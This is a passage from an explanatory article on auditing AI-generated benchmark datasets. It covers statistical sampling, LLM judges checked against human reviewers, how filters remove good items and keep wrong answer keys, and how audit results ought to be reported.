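If the true rate is higher, the bet loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a bet ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach £20, the auditors can rule out a rate of 10% or more with a 5% risk of error. This takes 32 sound items in a row, three more than a sample of fixed size would need, because the auditors are free to stop at any time. If one item fails, the total rises to 57. The auditors can find the full interval by repeating the bet for other rates, in both directions.

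*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATLAS, a method that combines a confidence sequence with adaptive sampling, in which earlier verdicts affect which items are drawn next. The main test used 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya whose species labels experts had already checked. ATLAS groups records by their original label, predicts each group's error rate and updates the predictions after each review. It draws more often from large groups whose verdicts are hard to predict, but still makes about 30% of its draws at random from all records.

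Uneven draws would normally bias the result, so each review contributes a corrected estimate:

estimate = predicted overall rate + M/(N × π) × (verdict − predicted group rate).

Here N is the number of records in the whole set, M is the number of unreviewed records in the chosen group and π is the chance of choosing that group. The verdict is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. Dividing by π gives more weight to rarely chosen groups. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise, but it is still right on average.

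ATLAS needed a median of 603 reviews to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence. The comparison method, a confidence sequence published by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas in 2020, needed 4,021. It drew records purely at random and made no predictions about groups.

| Confidence sequence | How it drew records | Median reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Waudby-Smith and Ramdas | At random | 4,021 |
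| ATLAS, with the same fixed prediction for every group | At random | 2,450 |
| ATLAS, with predictions updated after each review | At random | 814 |
| ATLAS, with predictions updated after each review | Adaptively | 603 |

Most of the reduction in reviews came from a better way of calculating the interval. Choosing records adaptively only reduced the number from 814 to 603, about a quarter.

A sample of fixed size is also a tougher comparison for the adaptive method. By the textbook formula, 1,481 random records would have been enough in Kenya. On two other collections with fewer wrong labels, the fixed sample was smaller than the adaptive one, at 748 versus 1,394 for photographs with 8.1% of labels wrong and 119 versus 281 for words in news text with 1.2% wrong. The textbook formula is too optimistic at such low rates and assumes that the error rate is already known, but benchmark audits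 often have error rates in this range. An audit of 100 items also leaves little time for the predictions to improve.

Adaptive sampling can do worse than random sampling. When the researchers reversed the ranking of groups by uncertainty for the first 100 reviews, ATLAS needed 17% more reviews than random sampling did. Another method, which drew records in proportion to their predicted chance of being wrong, typically failed to reach the target within 5,000 reviews in Kenya. The records most likely to be wrong are the best ones to repair, but they are not necessarily the most useful for estimating the error rate, because another review adds little in a group where nearly every label is wrong.

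### A fresh sample after every change

An audit result applies only to the set of items the auditors sampled from. If the rail company rewrites its prompt, the new items may have new faults, and the old failure rate does not apply to them.

If the company applies a new filter after the audit, it can treat the audited items that pass as a sample of the remaining set only if it designed the filter without looking at the audit. Usually, though, the audit is the reason for the filter. Suppose that four of the six faulty items contain the phrase "half the fare" and the other two contain "the usual refund", and the company deletes every item with either phrase. The sample then has no faulty items, but the set still contains items with other ambiguous phrases that the sample happened not to include. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem with MisleadQA by finalising the questions before the audit.

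A company that can review 200 items could review 50 in each of two rounds of development and 100 from the finished set. In the development rounds it can pick the most suspicious items, because the aim is to find faults. The last 100 should be a new random sample. If the company changes the prompt or a filter because of what it finds in that sample, it needs another random sample before it can publish a failure rate for the new version.

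## How do human audits and automatic filters check each other?

The rail company's filters removed 1,000 of the original 5,000 items before the audit began. Reviewing the remaining 4,000 shows how many faulty items the filters missed, but auditors must also read rejected items to find out how many sound ones the filters removed. In turn, a filter's results on the whole set can sometimes make a small human audit more precise.

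### What each kind of filter can miss

| Filter | Faults it can catch | Faults it can miss | Good items it may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format rules | Missing options, no key, cut-off text | A wrong key in a well-formed item | Sound items with an unusual layout |
| Duplicate removal | Near-copies | The same case in different words | Two cases that differ in one important number |
| LLM judge | Unclear wording, contradictions, wrong topic | Errors that the judge would make itself | Correct but unusual items |
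| Agreement among solving models | Keys that the models' answers contradict | Ambiguities that every model reads the same way | Hard items that the models get wrong |
| Difficulty filter | Items too easy to separate models | Wrong keys, which make items look hard | Easy items on important topics |

Duplicate removal can delete items that a benchmark about refund rules needs. Two items may differ only in whether a train is 59 or 61 minutes late, but only the longer delay qualifies for a refund, so a good benchmark needs both.

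Format rules check only the structure they were written for. In early runs, the software that built *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese financial certification exams, sometimes treated a list of conditions inside a question as the answer options. A rule that checks only whether an item has options would miss this error, which people found when they reviewed the output.

Filters that judge items one at a time also can't detect a missing topic. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) assess generated tests of AI agents with *SynAE*, a tool that measures validity, resemblance to real data and diversity separately. They degraded existing test sets in controlled ways, such as by repeating some records or making others invalid, and concluded that no single measure was enough to describe a set's quality.

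### Faulty items kept and good items lost

Suppose the rail company's reviewers also judge a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 removed items and find 40 sound. Together with the six failures among 100 accepted items, this result gives an estimate for all 5,000 items.

| | Sound | Faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the filters | 3,760 | 240 | 4,000 |
| Removed by the filters | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
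| Total | 4,160 | 840 | 5,000 |

The company can calculate the residual failure rate from the first row alone (240 out of 4,000, or 6%), but it needs both rows to judge the filters. They caught 600 of the 840 faulty items, a sensitivity of 71%, and passed 3,760 of the 4,160 sound ones, a specificity of 90%. They wrongly rejected about 400 sound items, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 300 to 500.

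At half a cent each, 400 replacements would cost only $2, unless the filters keep removing the same kind of item.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* proves that reviewing any number of accepted items cannot put a useful limit on this loss. The paper is about searches that select documents for people to read, where leaving out a relevant document corresponds to removing a good item. The proof compares two sets that differ only in their removed items, which are all faulty in one set and all sound in the other. Reviewers who read only accepted items could not tell the two sets apart.

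Auditors therefore have to sample the excluded pool, the items that the filter removed. If p₀ is the share of items removed, and none of n randomly chosen removed items is sound, then with 95% confidence

share of all items wrongly removed ≤ p₀ × (1 − 0.05^(1/n)).

The term in brackets is the upper limit for a clean sample, about 3/n, applied to sound items in the excluded pool. If the company had found no sound items among its 100, the limit would be 20% × 3%, or 0.6% of the original set, which is about 30 items.

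The paper also proves that no other way of choosing which items to audit can do much better. To rule out a loss of m good items from a pool of N₀ removed items, auditors have to read on the order of N₀/m of them, even if they also read every accepted item.

A loss that is small overall can still be large for one category. Only 120 of the accepted rail items are about lost tickets. If the filters had wrongly removed another 100, that would be just 2% of the 5,000 items but nearly half of the good lost-ticket items. It makes sense to sample removed items from each category and to review more of them where the filters removed an unusually large share.

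A filter in *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) probably caused losses of this kind. The researchers built a collection of medical questions and answers for training, not testing, but the filter would work the same way on a benchmark. The model gpt-oss-120b answered each multiple-choice question eight times, and the researchers dropped the question if the model never gave the labelled answer. This removed about 42,000 questions.

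Among questions whose labels came from people, gpt-oss-120b missed 8.4% and Qwen3.8-27B missed 5.6%. Qwen3.8-27B must therefore have given the labelled answer at least once on at least a third of the questions that gpt-oss-120b missed. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but others were probably answers to sound questions that were hard for gpt-oss-120b.

### LLM judges compared with people

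Several recent comparisons between LLM judges and people were made on training data. One bad example among hundreds of thousands does little harm in training, but a bad test item can lower a model's score by a point. A filter good enough for training may therefore be too lenient for a benchmark.

For *LuxIT* (Valline, Lothritz and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 wrote 245,624 pairs of instructions and answers in Luxembourgish for training other models. GPT-5 mini then scored each pair from 1 to 3 for language, factual accuracy, following the instruction, and helpfulness. Removing every pair that scored 1 on any criterion left 92.6%. Three native speakers used the same scale on 100 random pairs, and by majority vote only 69.0% passed. The 95% confidence interval is about 59% to 77%, so chance can't explain the gap.

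The judge was stricter than people on factual accuracy, averaging 2.40 on the sampled pairs compared with their 2.84, but more lenient on helpfulness, averaging 2.74 compared with their 2.29. The average and spread of people's helpfulness scores imply that about 28% of them were 1s, a score the judge gave to only 0.1% of all pairs. Helpfulness could therefore account for nearly the whole gap in pass rates, so rewriting the judge's instructions for that criterion would be a better first step than replacing the judge.

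The human pass rate of 69% is not a firm standard for evaluating the judge either, because the reviewers' agreement was only fair on language (Fleiss' kappa 0.243) and poor on the other three criteria. Better instructions for the reviewers might have changed the human pass rate as well.

For MeditronFO, one clinician reviewed 60 items from an earlier version of the data and rejected ten. Two LLM judges assessed the same items.

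| Judge | Items the clinician rejected that the judge flagged | Items the clinician accepted that the judge passed | Factual errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9 of 10 | 33 of 50 | 3 of 6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 10 | 39 of 50 | 3 of 6 |

The judges flagged most of the bad items but found only half of the factual errors. A low score on any of five criteria was enough to flag an item, so a judge could flag a bad item without identifying what was wrong with it. Both judges also raised many false alarms. As a filter, Gemini would have removed 26 of the 60 items, including 17 that the clinician had accepted.

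These rates may not hold for other data. On a larger sample from the final collection, Gemini flagged only 12% of items by the same rule, so it must have flagged fewer than a third of the good ones. Correcting the 12% for Gemini's errors would require new human verdicts.

An LLM judge can also be stricter than people. In *Dual Optimal*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of good and bad replies to train models to be less flattering and less evasive, and also used the data to score models. An LLM judge and a graduate student independently audited a random sample of the filtered data for three types of fault.

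| Fault | Judge | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic or contradictory scenario | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| Good reply misrepresents the scenario | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| Bad reply gives no useful contrast | 8.8% | 4.9% |

Wang, Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge was over-sensitive and the human figures are more reliable, because the judge reported more faults on each of nine detailed criteria. But the same pattern would appear if the student had missed about half of the faults. A third person could settle the question by examining the items on which the two disagreed, without knowing which of the two flagged each one.

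Close agreement with people does not show what a model judge bases its labels on. Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, tested AMALIA, Portugal's publicly funded language model, on deciding whether texts express a moral view about authority. AMALIA agreed with trained human coders almost as well as models eight to thirteen times its size did. Pita then split the instructions into separate yes/no questions and combined the answers using a fixed rule from the underlying theory. This reproduced only about half of AMALIA's performance, which suggests AMALIA often reached the right label through surface features such as vocabulary.

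A benchmark filter could have the same weakness. If a judge scores polished wording higher, its scores will match human judgments as long as the polished items happen to be the sound ones. It will fail when a new generator produces polished items with wrong answer keys.

### Testing a filter with altered labels

Auditors can also plant faults to test a filter. Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) did this in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* for a filter that checks labels on course reviews. GPT-5 nano wrote 10,000 reviews, each meant to express a positive, negative or neutral view of one to three aspects of a course, such as workload or exam fairness. The filter, a GPT-4.1 mini judge, scored each review by how many of its labels the text supported.

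The researchers tested the filter on real student comments that people had already labelled. They left some labels unchanged, reversed the sentiment of others and added aspects that the comments did not mention. The filter rejected 89% of the reversed labels and 87% of the invented ones, but kept only 69% of the correct ones.

Whether that is good enough depends on how many labels were wrong to begin with. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, a filter with these rates would reduce that to about 1%, but it would also discard 31% of the correct labels. Of all the labels it discarded, 87% would be correct. In the test, nearly half of the labels were wrong, so the filter's rejections looked much more accurate.

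Three people also checked 610 labels on 300 of the generated reviews, and a majority found the labelled aspect in 70% of cases. This share rose from 55% for the quarter of labels with the lowest filter scores to 79% for the quarter with the highest. The filter's scores were therefore informative, but even in the top quarter, the majority did not find the labelled aspect in about one case in five. People agreed with the labelled sentiment even less often, only 38% of the time.

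Aperstein and Apartsin used the filter to choose training reviews but left the 1,000 test reviews unfiltered. The test reviews had the same average score as the full collection. When they counted only test reviews whose labels the filter fully supported, a model's score for detecting aspects rose from 0.276 to 0.307. Wrong test labels had probably lowered the score, although reviews with clear labels may also be easier.

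Planted faults are useful only if they reach the filter. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a study of mistakes in checks on benchmarks, describes a test that changed the formatting of multiple-choice questions. On two benchmarks, none of the changes reached the scoring program, because it built its own version of each question. On a third, five of the six formatting methods altered the question, but the program read only the answer options. Unchanged scores in such a test would look like evidence of robustness. Before counting how many planted faults a filter catches, auditors should inspect the exact text it receives.

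### Combining a judge's verdicts with people's

A judge can rate every item cheaply but may be biased, while people can review only a few. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced under that name in 2023, combines the two. It uses the human sample to measure the judge's bias and then corrects the judge's overall result:

estimated pass rate = judge's rate on all items + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample).

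Suppose an automatic judge rates all 10,000 items in a set and passes 94%. People review a random sample of 200 items and pass 88%, while the judge passes 95% of the same sample. The judge is 7 points too lenient on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 94% − 7 points, or 87%.

The method does not require an accurate judge, because a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between the human and judge pass rates over the whole set. The correction also works if the sample's items are slightly better than those in the full set, as the 95% and 94% suggest. However, it treats human verdicts as correct, so any errors caused by faults that people miss remain in the estimate.

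The uncertainty depends on how often the judge and people disagree about the same item. Let D be the share of sampled items on which they disagree, d the difference between their pass rates and n the size of the sample. The standard error is

√((D − d²) / n).

The two pass rates do not determine D. The judge rejected ten of the 200 items and people rejected 24, but these two sets may or may not overlap.

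| Of the judge's ten rejections, people also reject | Disagreements | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 14 | 83.5% to 90.5% |
| Six | 22 | 82.5% to 91.5% |
| None | 34 | 81.4% to 92.6% |

The human verdicts alone would give an estimate of 88%, plus or minus 4.5 points. Adding the judge narrows this interval in the best case, barely changes it in the middle one and widens it in the worst. Readers cannot calculate the interval if an audit publishes only the two pass rates.

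A small change to the method avoids most of the harm from a poor judge. In the middle case, people passed 172 of the 190 items that the judge passed (90.5%) and four of the ten that it rejected (40%). Weighting these by the judge's verdicts on the full set gives

0.94 × 90.5% + 0.06 × 40% = 87.5%,

with a margin of about 4.2 points. If the judge's verdicts had nothing to do with people's, both groups would have about the same human pass rate, and the result would be close to the human estimate.

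For LuxIT, the calculation would need the judge's pass rate on all the pairs (92.6%), the human pass rate on the 100-pair sample (69.0%) and the judge's pass rate on that same sample. Comparing only the first two ignores the possibility that the sample was slightly better or worse than the whole set.

### Why difficulty filters collect wrong keys

Developers often remove items that current models answer correctly, because such items can't show which model is better. This makes wrong keys more common. Suppose 5% of the keys in a set are wrong. Models miss 95% of those items, because they rarely give the same wrong answer as the key, and they miss 20% of the sound ones. If the developers keep only the missed items, the share of wrong keys becomes

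(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 20%.

The better the models, the worse this gets.

| Share of sound items that models miss | Wrong keys among the items kept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 2% | 71% |

A filter that keeps only items on which models agree with the key has the opposite effect. In the first example, it would cut the share of wrong keys from 5% to 0.3%, but also remove a fifth of the sound items, including the hardest. Both filters split the set by whether models agree with the key. The items on which they disagree include both wrong keys and hard questions, and people have to tell them apart.

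The best-known case is *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Human experts wrote its questions, but a difficulty filter works the same way whoever wrote them. In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientific research, used one of its tools and independent experts to check 321 of its chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about half, while the rest depended on interpretation.

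Ríos traces the errors to the way the exam's developers selected questions that models had failed. Light checking is another likely cause. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. Nobody has measured the error rate before selection, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed. The exam's developers later found an error rate of 18% in their own check.

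The exam remained in use, and *Nature* published a study of it in January 2026. By then it had 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts (University of Sydney, 2026). The following month, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented a revised version, which confirmed 668 questions as originally written, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. These counts do not give the share of questions with wrong answers, because some corrections changed only the explanation, and many questions are uncertain simply because they are hard to verify.

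On the questions with a corrected problem or answer, the models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. This is consistent with many of the original "failures" being correct answers marked wrong. However, models also helped check the questions and suggest corrections, so some of the new answers may have moved towards the answers models tend to produce.

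Other projects send the suspicious items back to people. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), contributors at a workshop wrote mathematical questions that at most three of five models could answer. After the full evaluation, the contributors reviewed every question of theirs that no model had solved. This focuses the review on suspicious items, but contributors may again overlook mistakes they missed when writing the questions.

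*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams, then took every multiple-choice question that no more than one model had answered correctly and checked it against the original exam. Two of these 73 questions had a wrong key. Others were hard, relied on an image or referred to another question that the models could not see. Statistical signals like those Truong and colleagues used can narrow such a search further, but a person still has to decide whether the models or the key is wrong.

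### When one model family writes, filters and answers

An agreement filter works poorly if the solver makes the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose 5% of the answer keys are wrong and the solver answers 80% of the sound items correctly. If it repeats 10% of the generator's errors, 0.7% of the keys that pass the filter are wrong. If it comes from the generator's model family and repeats 60% of the errors, 3.8% are wrong. Those wrong keys would favour other models from that family.

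MeditronFO offers weak evidence of shared errors. Its solver, gpt-oss-120b, also wrote the generated questions and their labels. The solver's miss rate was 2.8 percentage points higher than Qwen3.8-27B's on human-labelled questions, but only 0.5 points higher on the exam-style questions it wrote. The second gap may be smaller because the solver repeated its own mistakes, or because the two sets contain different questions.

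Aperstein and Apartsin had the same concern, because OpenAI models both wrote and filtered their course reviews. They repeated the altered-label test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with the human labels slightly better than the OpenAI filter did (kappa 0.62 versus 0.56). A model from another family can therefore filter at least as well, but the test doesn't measure whether the OpenAI filter is lenient towards text by OpenAI models, because real students wrote the comments.

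In a further experiment, models from four companies wrote reviews from the same 150 prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 checked all of them. It found that the sentiment matched the label in 76% of cases for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, 86% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 90% for Zhipu's GLM-4.6. GPT-5.2 did not obviously favour OpenAI's model, but a small preference can't be ruled out, because GPT-5 nano may be the weaker writer.

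Judges can also disagree strongly without favouring their own model family. In another part of the MeditronFO study, LLM judges compared answers from a newly trained medical model with those from MedGemma, a member of Google's Gemma family. The new model won 41% of comparisons when a Gemma model was the judge, but only 29% when a Qwen model was, so the Gemma judge was less favourable to its own family than the Qwen judge was. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues report results for each judge separately, so readers can see how much the results depend on the choice of judge.

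Using different model families to write, filter and answer items reduces the risk of shared errors, but all of them may have learned the same misconception. Every model that checked the rail company's first refund item read "half the fare" in the same way. Some of the human reviews should therefore go to a random sample of the items that every model approved, because disagreement among the models can't reveal faults in those items.

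## How should audit results be reported?

Suppose the rail company reports its audit in one sentence: "Experts reviewed a sample of the items and found 94% valid." Readers can't tell how many items the experts read, how the company chose the sample, whether anyone checked the answer keys, or whether the faulty items are still in the set. Published papers often leave out the same facts.

### What papers report now

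Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. People labelled, wrote or checked data in 314 of them, but only 18% of the papers with human annotation reported an error rate. Most of these rates came from a sample, with a median size of 200. No team gave a statistical reason for its sample size, and many picked a round number. No team gave a confidence interval for its agreement coefficient either. Only 16 of the 293 papers with automatically produced data mentioned a human check. Some teams may have run checks they didn't report, but readers can't take those into account.

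A bare error rate can be misleading, as it was for TACRED, a dataset in the survey whose labels describe relations between things named in a text. Its developers inspected 300 labels and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Another team later put the figure at about 50%, but it examined only part of the dataset, a sample Klie and colleagues call biased. A third team inspected the whole dataset and found errors in 23.9% of it.

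Sample size can't explain the gap between the 6.7% and 23.9% error rates for TACRED, though Klie and colleagues cite the dataset as a reason for larger samples and recommend at least 500 items. Twenty errors in 300 items give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 10%, so a sample of that size would almost never show a rate of 6.7% by chance if the true rate were 23.9%. The developers must have drawn an unrepresentative sample, applied a looser standard or missed many errors. If they had checked 3,000 items in the same way, they would probably have published a similar figure with a narrower confidence interval. Readers therefore need to know how a team chose and judged its items, as well as how many it checked.

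Reports on language-model benchmarks have similar gaps. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Language models generated at least some of the items in 31.2% of the benchmarks. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measures the ability it is supposed to measure (construct validity). Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models' scores.

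*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looked at how eight works on text data evaluated their methods. None reported validity with a dedicated, reproducible measure, though two covered it partly. "Validity" has a narrower meaning in this survey. It means that the text is grammatical, complete and correctly formatted, and faults of this kind are some of the easiest to count. Zhang and colleagues chose the eight works to represent different methods, and several are about training data, so the result is not an estimate for benchmarks in general.

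### Counts from generation to release

An audit report should begin with the number of items that entered and left each stage. Under CONSORT, the reporting standard for randomised trials, medical researchers similarly include a diagram of how many participants remained at each stage.

These counts show how much of the released set people have read. LG-Bench's developers published theirs, so readers can work out that most of its questions had no expert review. The counts also show how heavily the developers filtered. If the filters removed nine items in ten, the remaining items may be a narrow selection of what the generator wrote, even if nearly all are sound.

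The report should also name the exact version of the generator and include its prompts and specification, because results are hard to reproduce without them. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a check of 85 software-engineering papers, 18 of which used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five of those 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none of the five fully reproduced the original results.

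### How the team reached its verdicts

Auditors should report whether they sampled at random, how many items they took from each category, and whether they drew the sample before or after the last change to the benchmark. If they drew it before, the result may describe items that no longer exist.

Researchers should report how many people reviewed each item, what they know about the subject and whether they helped build the benchmark. They should also report whether reviewers saw the answer key or the filter results before judging an item, because both can sway reviewers. The report should include the exact wording of each review question and the standard for a pass.

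Finally, the report should state the rule for settling disagreements and how many items received each split of votes. The same votes on the rail items gave a failure rate of 2%, 6% or 15%, depending on the rule.

### Separate and joint pass rates

An item has to meet every criterion to be usable, so auditors should report how many items passed each criterion and how many passed them all. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 cases that tests whether models can suggest good hypotheses from incomplete evidence. GPT-5.4 prepared the cases from expert documents, such as accident reports, and removed the documents' conclusions. Experts then judged 60 of the cases on four criteria. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

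| Criterion | Cases that passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| The context gives enough background and facts | 57 | 95% |
| The context allows more than one plausible hypothesis | 60 | 100% |
| The hypothesis captures the source's main claims | 60 | 100% |
| The evidence supports the hypothesis | 58 | 97% |
| All four | 55 | 92% |

Readers could not have calculated the 92% from the other four figures. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the failure rates for each criterion, then

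1 − (f₁ + f₂ + …) ≤ joint pass rate ≤ 1 − (the largest f).

The joint rate, the share of items that pass every criterion, is lowest when every failure falls on a different item and highest when the failures overlap as much as possible. For HypoArena, the limits are 92% and 95%. HypoArena reports 92%, so no case failed more than one criterion. The range is narrow because failures were rare. If 90% of items passed each of four criteria, the joint rate could be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

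With five failures in 60, the 95% confidence interval for the joint pass rate is about 82% to 97%. Zhong and colleagues do not give an interval or explain how they combined the verdicts of the two or three experts in each field.

Zhong and colleagues break the result down by field, with 20 cases from each of three fields. The pass rate was 80% for biomedical science, 95% for social science and 100% for financial analysis. Biomedical science has the most cases of the three, so weighting each field by its size lowers the overall rate from 92% to 89%. The other three fields, which contain 467 of the 988 cases, had no human audit. In their main text, Zhong and colleagues accurately describe the result as evidence of quality "on the audited subset", but in an appendix they overstate it by writing that it "validates the robustness" of how they built the data.

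The human criteria also omit leaks, where a case's context gives away the hypothesis that the model is supposed to find. A leak makes the case useless. An AI agent checked for leaks, but none of the experts' four questions was directly about them. An audit report should therefore list any faults that only the filters checked for.

### Keeping different kinds of evidence apart

In *ProfileFoundry*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) released records of 100,000 invented adults for testing AI systems and deliberately did not combine pass rates, coverage and automatic checks into one quality score. A rule-based program generated the records, but a combined score poses the same problem for items written by a language model.

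In the five countries with enough reference data, all 90,000 invented people passed every consistency check, including one that nobody's recorded history began before they were born. Selvam and Ghosh also compared the population's shares by age and sex, education and marital status with public statistics, and recorded the largest difference for each. They had aimed for these differences to average at most 7 percentage points in each country, but the averages were between 7.4 and 8.9.

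Selvam and Ghosh report both perfect consistency and a missed population target. A combined score could have hidden the miss. They also point out that the consistency checks test compliance with their own rules, not whether those rules are realistic. A benchmark report should likewise keep item pass rates separate from coverage results.

ProfileFoundry also guards against outdated results. Selvam and Ghosh identify the release by hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file, and use a program to check that the numbers in their paper still match the data. Benchmark developers could do the same, so that nobody mistakes an old audit for evidence about a new version.

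Although filter results and human verdicts are different kinds of evidence, readers need to see them side by side for the same items, because two separate pass rates don't show how far the rejections overlap. A table can show this by counting the items that passed both the filter and the human audit, failed both, passed only the filter, and passed only the human audit.

### What happened to the failures?

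Removing the faulty items found in an audit barely changes the rest of the set. A random sample is no more likely to contain faulty items than the rest of the set, so the unread items have, on average, the same failure rate as the sample. If auditors review n of N items, find a failure rate of p and remove the k failures, then

estimated failure rate after removal = (N − n) × p / (N − k).

After the rail company removed the faulty items found in its first audit, the expected fault rate was 3,900 × 0.06 / 3,994, or 5.9%, compared with 6% before. The company read 2.5% of the items, so it could expect to remove only about 2.5% of the faults, and it would have to read half the set to remove half of them this way.

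A report that gives only the state of the sample after repairs is misleading. All the audited items may now be valid, but readers learn nothing from this about the unaudited items. Auditors should report the failure rate they found before any repairs, then say what they did with the failures. If they traced a fault to its source and changed unread items as well, they should say how many they changed and give the result of a new random sample.

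### Existing guidance

Several published guides cover parts of such a report, but most have a broader purpose.

| Guidance | What it offers | What an item audit also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and upkeep | Measurable quality criteria |
| DataRubrics | Labels for how a team made and checked its data | The results of the check |
| Software-engineering guidelines | Rules on reporting models, prompts and human validation | Details specific to benchmark items |
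| Anthropic's evaluation guidance | Advice on tasks, scoring and human checks | A sampling method and a failure rate |

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* that datasheets are useful for transparency but provide no standard for judging the answers to their open-ended questions. Their alternative, DataRubrics, labels papers on ten aspects of data quality, including quality assurance. Each label needs a reason and a reference to the relevant part of the paper.

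Labels can be wrong even after expert review. Experts labelled 100 papers, and a second expert checked each one. When Winata and colleagues re-examined 100 of these annotations with help from GPT-4.1 mini, they judged 26% incorrect, although the model's suggestions may have influenced them. The researchers also found that annotators often mistook human annotations for a model's. Developers can prevent this by stating who or what wrote each item, key and label.

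Baltes and colleagues separate what researchers must report from what they should report, and say which details belong in the paper and which can go in a supplement. For an audit, the paper should give the sample size, failure rate, interval and number of unread items, while the verdicts on each item can go in a supplement.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* covers tests of how AI affects its users' wellbeing. It recommends that developers report how well automatic graders agree with human experts, inspect some transcripts by hand and avoid ambiguous items. It also suggests at least 100 items for complex conversations and 1,000 for simpler tests. Those are sizes for the whole evaluation, not for an audit sample.

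The survey by Klie and colleagues comes closest to what an audit needs. They ask for the number and background of annotators, the size of any subset, the method for settling disagreements, and an error rate with its confidence interval. Bean and colleagues also make the useful recommendation to publish the completed checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for every skipped item. Readers can then see, for example, that nobody checked the category tags.

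### A sample report

Suppose the rail company corrects its specification, generates a second version of its benchmark and audits it. Its report could look like this.

| Stage | Items removed | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | – | 5,200 |
| Format check | 180 | 5,020 |
| Removal of near-copies | 240 | 4,780 |
| LLM judge | 390 | 4,390 |
| Comparison with other models' answers | 290 | 4,100 |
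| Human audit | 9 | 4,091 |

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How did the company draw the sample? | It finalised the 4,100 items on 2 March and drew 200 at random the next day. It had fixed the sample size in advance. |
| Who reviewed the items? | Two former ticket clerks, who had no part in building the benchmark, judged every item independently. |
| What did they see? | They answered each question before seeing the key. They never saw the filters' verdicts. |
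| How did they settle disagreements? | Both clerks rejected four items and one clerk rejected another ten. A third clerk examined all 14 and confirmed nine failures. |
| How many faults did they miss? | The same procedure caught 16 of 20 planted errors. |
| Does the set match its blueprint? | The shares by tag are 41% delays, 30% cancellations, 20% missed connections and 9% lost tickets. The targets were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. No item combines a lost ticket with a partial refund. |
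| What did the company do with the failures? | It removed the nine items and changed nothing else. Nobody has reviewed the other 3,900 items. |

| Criterion | Failures in 200 items | Failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key is correct | 2 | 1.0% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| There is one defensible answer | 4 | 2.0% | 0.5% to 5.0% |
| The category tag fits | 2 | 1.0% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
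| The case is plausible | 3 | 1.5% | 0.3% to 4.3% |
| All of the above | 9 | 4.5% | 2.1% to 8.4% |

The separate failures add up to 11 because two items failed on two criteria each.

The clerks also judged 100 items chosen at random from the 680 that the LLM judge or the comparison of answers had removed. The company mixed these with the others, so the clerks did not know which had been removed.

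| Filters' decision | Clerks found sound | Clerks found faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (200 of 4,100 reviewed) | 191 | 9 |
| Removed (100 of 680 reviewed) | 30 | 70 |

The filters removed an estimated 204 sound items, with a 95% confidence interval of about 140 to 270. The clerks agreed with the filters on 261 of the 300 items they checked, or 87%, but removed items are over-represented in that sample. Weighting the removed and kept items by the size of each group gives an estimated agreement of 92%.

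### Three claims rewritten

The company's marketing team drafts three claims about the benchmark. The first implies that experts read every item, the second that removing the known failures repaired the whole set, and the third that a good match with the company's own blueprint proves the set covers everything travellers ask about. Yan and colleagues were more careful with PAL-Bench, claiming only that its structures exist in real photo albums.

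| Draft claim | Claim that the data support |
|---|---|
| "Experts validated the benchmark." | "Two former ticket clerks reviewed a random 200 of the 4,100 items that passed our filters. Nine items failed (4.5%, 95% confidence interval 2.1% to 8.4%)." |
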